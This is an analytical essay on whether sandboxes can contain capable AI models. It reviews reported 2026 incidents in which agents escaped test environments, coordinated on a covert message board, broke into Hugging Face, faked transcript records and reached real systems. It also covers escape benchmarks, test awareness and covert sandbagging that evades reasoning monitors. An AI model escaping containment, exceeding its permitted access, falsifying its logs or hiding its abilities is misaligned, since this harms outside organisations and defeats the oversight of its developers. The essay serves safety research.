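The earlier example of a sandbox with fifty undiscovered flaws can show how much repairs might help. Suppose the next model has a 5% chance of finding each flaw, and staff can repair five a week if they stop other work.

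| Length of delay | Flaws left | Chance that the model finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs, any length | 50 | about 92% |
| Two weeks of repairs | 40 | about 87% |
| Six weeks of repairs | 20 | about 64% |
| Nine weeks of repairs | 5 | about 23% |

The repair rate is invented, and real repairs would probably slow down as the easy flaws ran out, but the pattern is still informative. If any single flaw lets the model out, the first few weeks of repairs achieve little, and most of the benefit comes near the end, when few flaws are left. A company that resumes early loses most of that benefit. A company with several good layers of defense would benefit sooner.

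A delay that barely postpones dangerous capabilities could still be useful if the next model enters a much better sandbox or has much better motives. The value of Anthropic's six-week delay depends on how much safety work gets done in that time. Roger Dearnaley commented under StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. This reassignment could matter more than the delay itself, because those researchers can continue their safety work after January.

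Improving an AI's motives may take far longer than improving the barriers that contain it. Lifland doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he believes such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and believes companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

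Cotra also wants companies, researchers and governments to develop minimum standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat on tests, with the same rules enforced on everyone. A company that slows down alone keeps its lead over its own model, but its competitors' models continue to improve, in sandboxes that may be no better than its own.

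## What happened when models left their test environments in 2026

Before 2026, the debate about containment relied mostly on thought experiments and the security record of sandbox software. The attack on Hugging Face in July and the smaller cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that year are evidence of what capable models do in real test environments.

What developers should do next depends on whether the models escaped because they were very good at finding a way out or because the way out was easy to find. Existing engineering methods could have stopped the escapes if the barriers were poor, but if the models were unusually able, better engineering may hold only until the next model arrives. In several of the 2026 cases, the model had no barrier to defeat because somebody had left the internet connection open.

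### A sandbox that OpenAI had tested

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident on August 26. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that block dangerous requests in its public products. It therefore relied mostly on the sandbox to contain them.

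Some tasks require extra software. OpenAI did not let the agents download it from the internet, but they could get software packages from an internal service that had a limited internet connection. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time." OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox. This is almost exactly what ordinary security standards call for.

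Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The two models were similar in scale, so size does not explain why the research model led the attack.

### Warning signs from May onward

The first signs appeared during training. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. On May 12, an agent in another training run left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and they came to use the service as a message board, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. By May 26, agents were using the service to reach the internet.

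An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around then. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the response in July did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. Staff investigated, discovered that someone had taken control of the service, and shut it down. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, fixed the weakness it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. An agent was on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

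This record is evidence against the premise that there is no visible sign when a system becomes able to leave. Agents were getting out of this environment more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and people at OpenAI saw them do it. The record fits better with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people get used to such signs, although part of the problem at OpenAI was that one team did not know what another had seen.

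The restart on July 7 also gives some evidence on whether repairs can keep up. OpenAI closed the weakness it knew about, and the agents found a different one in about a day. We would expect this if, as in the example of the fifty flaws, many flaws remained and any one of them was enough.

The leaks may also have changed the model. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the package service. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as agents passing data to each other, had risen sharply during the run. Training in a faulty container probably made the model more likely to look for the same kind of fault later. The classic argument leaves out this effect because it treats the container as separate from the AI, and as fixed while the AI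 becomes more capable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examines the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of July 8, one stuck on an impossible task set up what became the main message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by July 13 about 1,200 had taken part. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

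Most of the agents on the board had hopeless tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved were about 47 times as likely to come up there as the rest. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the required way.

METR believes the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. But the agents also got in each other's way and sometimes quarreled over shared equipment.

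A developer who judged the models' relative intelligence by carefully measuring what one isolated agent could do would have underestimated what 1,200 could do with shared notes. In the earlier calculations, each agent had its own small chance of finding a flaw, but with a message board, all the other agents could immediately use what one discovered.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers, took a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private collections of code. They used ordinary methods, such as login details that people had accidentally left exposed online, as well as previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

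The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own networks and had administrator control of a research cluster by July 19. Agents running on a different unreleased model contributed by reusing material the earlier agents had left behind. So a break-in may leave the environment easier to escape than it was before.

OpenAI took a long time to notice what the agents had done. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19, eleven days after the agents regained internet access, led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the agents' activity to the attack on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

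OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's reasoning on much of its other work, but not on these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this calculation after adjusting the monitors to recognize this kind of behavior, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

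### How much the two investigations can show

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production setup cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The experiments compared the instructions and supporting software of a public product with the much simpler instructions that OpenAI gives research models during tests. A drop of that size would have left about seven attackers instead of 700. Seven could still have done serious damage if they had shared what they found, although with so few agents the message board might never have become active.

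OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave several questions out of METR's investigation, including how effective the safeguards were and how far the security breach extended. The independent investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did and why, but it does not assess whether OpenAI's barriers were weak. On that question, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account. When the reports came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. OpenAI was still reviewing why early signals had not led to a faster response.

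Some agents had also tampered with the records the investigators used. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the examples the investigators found were small tests. They could not rule out better-hidden cases, though they thought they would have seen some intermediate attempts if agents had got that far. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR stated that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

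No law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Booth reports that the disclosure laws in California and New York apply only when an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while."

At least one case became public only because outsiders found it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not disclosed the episode. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and companies that search their records carefully may look worse than companies that don't.

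### Barriers that failed, were misconfigured or did not exist

The year's incidents are quite different as evidence about containment, because only some of the models had to defeat any safeguards to get out. News coverage often groups the incidents together as escapes.

| Case | Date | State of the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, in a partner's test | January | Misconfigured, with the internet left open |
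| Claude Mythos Preview, told to try to escape | Disclosed in April | Defeated |
| OpenAI's long-running model, which posted to GitHub | Disclosed July 20 | Defeated |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 8 to 13 | Defeated |
| Three Claude models, in a partner's tests | From April, disclosed July 30 | Misconfigured, with the internet left open |
| OpenAI models, in a partner's tests | Disclosed August 4 | Misconfigured, with the internet left open |
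| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a UK government test | July 25 to 28 | None, since testers allowed internet access |
| OpenAI research model | September 20 | Partly misconfigured |

The three cases in which a model defeated a barrier are the most useful for testing the argument about relative intelligence. In one, Anthropic instructed Mythos Preview to try to break out of its sandbox. Fortune (2026) reported that the model escaped the sandbox, which was disconnected from the internet, and then found a way to email a researcher. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) adds that the model published details online of what it had done. According to Tech Newsday, Anthropic called the method "moderately sophisticated" in its documentation.

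Anthropic supplied the motive, so this case is evidence that the model was able to leave, but almost no evidence about whether it would have tried unprompted. Publishing the details did, however, go further than escaping required. The sandbox cannot have had a true air gap, because an email needs a path out. The separation must have depended at least partly on software.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that escaped its sandbox without being instructed to. OpenAI had given it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour looking for a weakness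 in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

Earlier models had faced the same kind of obstacle, failed to find a weakness, and given up on posting. This is the closest the 2026 record comes to a direct comparison of different models facing similar barriers. It supports the premise that a container can become less safe as the model inside improves. But OpenAI attributes the difference largely to persistence, so the earlier models might also have found the weakness if they had kept trying for an hour.

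OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries in the contest cited it. The information was harmless, but the case shows that developers can't undo an escape once someone outside has used the result.

### Incidents without a break-out

Anthropic's cases were very different. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The tests belonged to Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a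 misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the most serious case, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack happened to have the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

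In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had recognized that this would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that its environment was staged, partly because the computers' date was in 2026. The third model, Anthropic's newest, looked through about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

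None of these models got past a barrier, and the methods they used against the three organizations were basic. The incidents therefore do little to show that superior ability defeats containment, but they are good evidence that companies can easily be wrong about whether a sandbox is closed. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

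OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident on August 4. Irregular had given OpenAI's models a test that was also meant to be offline, and a model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI that related incidents at other companies came from the same testing environment. The two rows in the table may therefore reflect one mistake, so they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

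According to *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*, a similar case occurred earlier, in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached real systems from another test that an outside partner had misconfigured. Again, the model's instructions described the environment as offline.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to make its tests realistic, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents had permission to attack only a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

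The institute had named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but had not told them how they were allowed to use the internet. It noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within roughly an hour. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). Only the agents' understanding of the rules kept them inside the test, and about 8% of runs went outside the rules, which indicates how little a developer can rely on instructions alone.

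OpenAI's September case falls between a misconfigured barrier and a defeated one, because a configuration error left a gap but the model had to find it. The model did so while working on a task that involved searching for information. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring caught the behavior within 15 minutes and that a person began to look at it three minutes later. The system that should have stopped the run automatically then failed, and staff did not manage to stop it by hand until about two and a half hours later. A later review found other attempts that the monitors had missed. The article confuses two of OpenAI's July cases, so its details deserve some caution, but it quotes OpenAI directly on the delay.

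This happened a month after OpenAI paused training to strengthen its environments. Monitoring caught the problem in minutes, compared with days in July, but the barrier still had a hole that the people who had just inspected it missed. OpenAI has since added controls at two independent layers, either of which would have blocked the model.

In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that another internal OpenAI model had tried to reach the internet after its permitted connection stopped working. The earlier cases also began with a broken environment.

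### What Anthropic found in its own sandboxes

In August, Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of models it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no example of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox to reach something it was not supposed to. Models did exploit several configuration mistakes, but none of these led to outside systems being compromised.

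This is some evidence that a well-built sandbox can hold current models, but the models Anthropic reviewed mostly had no instruction to escape. Mythos Preview had got out of a sandbox when told to try. The review therefore can't show whether the models stayed inside because the barrier was strong or because they were not trying to leave, and the same is true of any record without escapes.

Anthropic also admits that in the cases it disclosed in July, it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. When the configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the models. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the configuration before every test, watch the model in real time, and let the model search the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision. Testers should also confirm that each task is possible, a precaution that follows from OpenAI's cases,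 where agents with impossible tasks caused much of the trouble.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested how much a model's tendency to break out depends on its training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. The same model did not behave nearly as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

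The extra training probably changed the model's inclinations much more than its skill, so the experiment is good evidence that two models of similar ability can differ greatly in how dangerous they are to contain. It provides no evidence about real barriers, because another language model simulated the sandbox and made up the result of every command, including whether an attempt to escape worked.

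### Weak barriers or able models

Much in OpenAI's own account supports Heidy Khlaaf's view that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed. The agents could reach a shared service that was connected to the internet, and many of them used the same login details for it. One of the flaws they used inside OpenAI's network in July was already public. Staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, and in July they restarted the tests two days after finding that somebody had taken over the package service. A cautious organization would have avoided several of these problems without knowing anything new about AI.

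Khlaaf, who once worked as a contractor on safety systems at OpenAI, told Booth that the nuclear industry and large technology companies have very different ideas of what counts as safe. OpenAI's later actions support her view. It blocked outbound connections from the affected environments, at least at first, and removed the package service from them entirely. It could have taken both steps in June, but it had left the connection in place because it made research easier.

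Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, drew a more worrying conclusion. He saw the incident as a warning about both losing control of AI and the security of AI companies. He asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain one of this ability.

OpenAI's failure to contain its model in July doesn't show that nobody could have contained it, so the word "cannot" is too strong. Hobbhahn's concern is better supported as a prediction about what companies will do. OpenAI is one of the best-funded AI developers in the world. It was testing how well its models could hack, so it had good reason to expect hacking, and it had checked the sandbox beforehand. If it still chose a convenient barrier over a strict one, other companies under the same commercial pressure will probably do so too.

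The agents' ability also mattered. They found flaws in commercial software that its makers had missed, and they did so again after OpenAI's repairs. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company whose defenses OpenAI had not designed, so OpenAI's mistakes can't explain the whole incident. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a specialist in the software that many sandboxes use, supports both explanations. It says this software does not really contain what runs inside it, because the underlying operating system has flaws. It also expresses surprise at how good agents already are at finding ways to combine several flaws.

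The two explanations are compatible, because a barrier's strength depends on who is trying to get through it. RAND's security levels rest on the same idea. A shared package service is a modest risk when the model inside gives up at the first obstacle, but a serious one when thousands of persistent agents examine it for days. Khlaaf is right that the weakness was there all along. Earlier models failed to use a similar weakness in the GitHub case, which suggests that ability and persistence determine when such a weakness becomes a serious risk.

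In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz also infers from the GitHub case that if a model suddenly finds several surprising ways out of a sandbox, developers should expect more intelligent models to find many others, even after they close the known ones. This is reasonable for similar sandboxes, and the events of July 8 and September 20 fit it. It is much less convincing for an environment with far fewer connections, which may have few other ways out.

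None of this required abilities beyond human understanding. OpenAI compared the agents' behavior to coordinated attacks by human hackers, and after it reported the flaws in the package software, the software's maker was able to reproduce and fix them. In Yudkowsky's terms, this was ordinary cognitive uncontainability. In the strong form, people would fail to recognize a way out even when they saw it. The agents' advantage over the people trying to contain them came largely from numbers, speed and persistence.

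The July agents were not in an environment built to the standard of a nuclear plant, with no physical connection to anything outside. Khlaaf and Hobbhahn would find it harder to agree about an environment like that.

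## Whether developers can tell in time that an AI is able to escape

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used skills that human hackers also have, so a developer who waited for signs of superhuman intelligence would have waited too long. To get a warning in time, developers have to measure the specific abilities that help a model escape. Several published tests measure some of these abilities, but they tend to arrive late and to underestimate the best models.

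### Which abilities matter

To break out of a software sandbox, a model usually has to discover a flaw and then exploit it by turning it into a working attack. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview's skill at both.

Mythos Preview showed a clear gain in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

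It was harder to judge how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. In May 2026, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to the model, 21 notable organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

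This is mildly reassuring for sandboxes made of very well-checked parts, which may have few flaws left to discover, but less so for sandboxes with known flaws that developers left unfixed because they seemed harmless. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both used Mythos Preview, reported that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack.

A model can also find mathematical weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, working with one researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about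 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break.

HAWK was a young scheme, and such reviews have turned up serious flaws at a late stage before. In an earlier US competition for schemes that resist quantum computers, a candidate called SIKE turned out to be completely breakable in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK result therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better than human cryptographers. But it weakens the argument that developers can trust a barrier because experts have studied it for a couple of years, since a model may now do a comparable amount of searching in days. Running several copies of the model together also helped, since one copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

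A model doesn't need to be good at everything to escape a sandbox. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that leading models fell short of the standard it sets for its own staff on every task it gave them. This is good reason to doubt that a model could do a researcher's job, but it is weak evidence that a sandbox would contain the model.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has uneven abilities, and its general ranking did not reveal its strength in cybersecurity. It came fourth on a composite index of general ability, behind three Anthropic models, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

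### What ExploitGym measures

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, is one of the best public measures of how well an AI can exploit software flaws. It uses 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent received a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to retrieve secret data. A second AI then read the record of the attempt to check that the agent had used the assigned flaw.

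Wang and colleagues first ran the test with some standard defenses switched off. They then switched those defenses on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Tasks solved with defenses off | Of these, solved again with defenses on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Every model faced the same defenses, which stopped all of Opus 4.6's attacks but only about 71% of Mythos Preview's. This supports the claim that a barrier's strength depends on the attacker, although Opus 4.6 solved too few tasks for a precise comparison.

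The headline scores exclude successes in which the agent used a different flaw from the one it was given. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, but it used a different flaw in 69 of them. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its successful tasks. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. Occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another. Wang and colleagues reasonably excluded these cases because they wanted to compare models on the same flaws. But an agent in a sandbox can use any flaw it finds, so a developer worried about escape should count them.

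The scores also went out of date quickly. In the May results, Mythos Preview scored about 17% across all tasks. noze reports 42.4% for Astra, which OpenAI released in September, though the testing conditions may have differed. Epoch AI estimates, from what the test's creators told it, that only about 65% of the flaws permit the required attack, so 42.4% would be close to two-thirds of the highest possible score.

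### A test of escape itself

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether models can escape. The researchers placed an agent in a container, a common kind of sandbox that shares the core of the host machine's operating system, and told it to read a file stored outside. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still inside a second sandbox.

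The researchers built a known type of weakness, such as a configuration mistake or an unrepaired flaw, into each of 18 tasks. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Each model had five attempts at each task.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in about half of its attempts (the paper gives 49% in one place and 56% in another). It did well on the two easiest levels, succeeded 40% of the time at level 3 and never succeeded at levels 4 and 5. Less than five months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once.

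These two results are not directly comparable. Mythos Preview had a budget 40 times as large for tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and one success in five attempts was enough for a task to count. But the budget can't explain the whole difference, because Claude Opus 4.6 failed 31 times and GPT-5.5 failed 32 times with the same budget, compared with 14 for Mythos Preview.

In all 14 of those failures, the sandbox stopped responding, generally because the model had broken it while attacking it. A crash ends the agent's attempt and is hard to miss, so it may alert developers to a clumsy escape. A more skillful model would presumably cause fewer crashes.

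Every sandbox in the test had a deliberate weakness, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could escape a carefully configured sandbox with up-to-date software. But while the researchers were developing the test, models found four unintended ways out that the researchers had overlooked, even though they were building a test of escape.

### Why a low score may be misleading

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes the company's evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. Passing a test proves that the model has an ability, but a model with that ability may still fail if the test is too short or the instructions are poor.

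More time makes a large difference for the most capable models. When Wang and colleagues extended their time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, with no clear sign of leveling off. A two-hour test is therefore a fair measure of the weaker model but underestimates the stronger one, whose ability is more important to know.

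Marchand and colleagues found a similar pattern with tokens. Across their tasks as a whole, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. They warn that a model that never succeeds at one budget may still find a weakness with a larger one. Attempts often cost only about a dollar each, so a developer can't assume that a model will stop after a few.

Some models give up early, so their scores on escape tests reflect their willingness to continue as well as their skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts to escape, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, it stopped before using up its budget, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. The same model might do much better with different instructions or a little more training.

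The clearest example comes from Anthropic's work on cryptography. A researcher asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, a widely used encryption standard. At first the model would not work on the problem because, it said, improvement was impossible. The researcher told it that models tend to think this and need a lot of prompting, then repeatedly urged it to look for new ideas. Three days later it had the central idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a version with seven of the standard's ten rounds. A tester who had accepted its first answer would have recorded that the model lacked the ability.

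Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws, but OpenAI worried that information about those flaws had been in its training data, so it built a version from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze. While taking it, however, Astra also discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. For containment, overestimating a model is usually less harmful than underestimating it, because it leads to a sandbox that is stronger than necessary.

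### Measuring a model that is already running

Even a perfect test requires developers to run the model, so during the first tests they rely on containment without knowing how capable the model is of escaping.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of evaluations, it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Some of that work had presumably been going on under the weaker ones. OpenAI did not confirm the Critical rating until September 1.

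OpenAI was right to act on a suspicion instead of waiting for confirmation. Acting early shortened the period in which a very capable model ran behind weaker barriers, but could not eliminate it. In July, an escape had happened during the measurement itself.

Sometimes no suitable test exists when developers need one. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April, it could find no public test of exploitation hard enough to measure the model, so it had the model search for new flaws and build attacks on them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute has had to keep building harder tests since 2023. According to Epoch AI, the lack of hard tests caused confusion because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on several older tests, making them look about equally capable.

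### When an ability grows between tests

A test result applies to one version of a model. Epoch AI points out that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through development) and the one that outside organizations received in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, while the April version was much stronger. If a sandbox had held the early checkpoint for weeks, this would have been little evidence that the sandbox could hold the April version.

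The step from one released model to the next can be just as large. The company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra. The rate doubled from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and rose from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any at the top level. A barrier as difficult as a typical easy challenge would have stopped Sol about 86% of the time and Astra about 37% of the time.

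Developers could prepare for sudden gains like these by building each sandbox for the ability they expect a year later. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which a year's margin would have covered. The upper end of the interval is 13 months, slightly more than the margin. This rule also depends on the trend, and developers cannot tell from a few years of data how large the next departure from it will be.

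### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it realizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that it often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 51% at the highest setting. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehavior it saw weak evidence about Astra's motives.

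OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognize by replaying real coding tasks from its staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was under 1% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. These figures leave out any case where a model noticed a test but didn't write that down.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change the result. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, so awareness of being tested probably isn't the main reason Astra looked better behaved.

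A model that thinks it is being tested may be on its best behavior, or it may behave worse because it decides that nothing it does matters. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took actions outside the scope of the test in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. Mythos 5 had published its malicious software after persuading itself that the real internet was staged.

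### Underperforming on purpose

When a model recognizes that its abilities are being tested, the main risk is that it will hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers.

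OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." The experiment shows that Astra can do this when told to, but gives no evidence that it has lowered a score on its own initiative, which a model would need some reason to do.

A model with a reason to escape could easily also have a reason to hide its abilities. If it expected developers to respond to a high score by strengthening its sandbox, it would do better to score low. Tests would then be least reliable for the models that developers most need to measure. With a cooperative model, the main difficulty is giving it enough time and encouragement to show what it can do.

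### What it means that nothing has escaped

Suppose developers run a model in a sandbox for a month and see no escape. An invented example shows roughly how much this should reassure them.

Before the month begins, the developers think there is a 30% chance that the model is able to escape. If it is able, it escapes during testing with probability *q*, and they notice. If it isn't able, it certainly stays inside. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is able to escape, given that they saw nothing, is

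0.3 × (1 − *q*) / [0.3 × (1 − *q*) + 0.7].

Suppose there are 1,000 such sandboxes, and 300 of them hold a model that could escape. If *q* is 0.9, 270 of those models escape and 30 remain. The developers see no escape from 730 sandboxes, and 30 of these, or about 4%, hold a model that could escape. If *q* is 0.1, only 30 models escape and 270 remain. The developers then see no escape from 970 sandboxes, and about 28% of these hold a model that could escape.

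In both cases, the developers observe the same thing, a month with no sign of escape. This is strong evidence that the sandbox works in the first case but barely changes their opinion in the second. Developers can therefore conclude very little from apparent containment until they have some idea of *q*, the chance that a model able to escape would already have shown itself.

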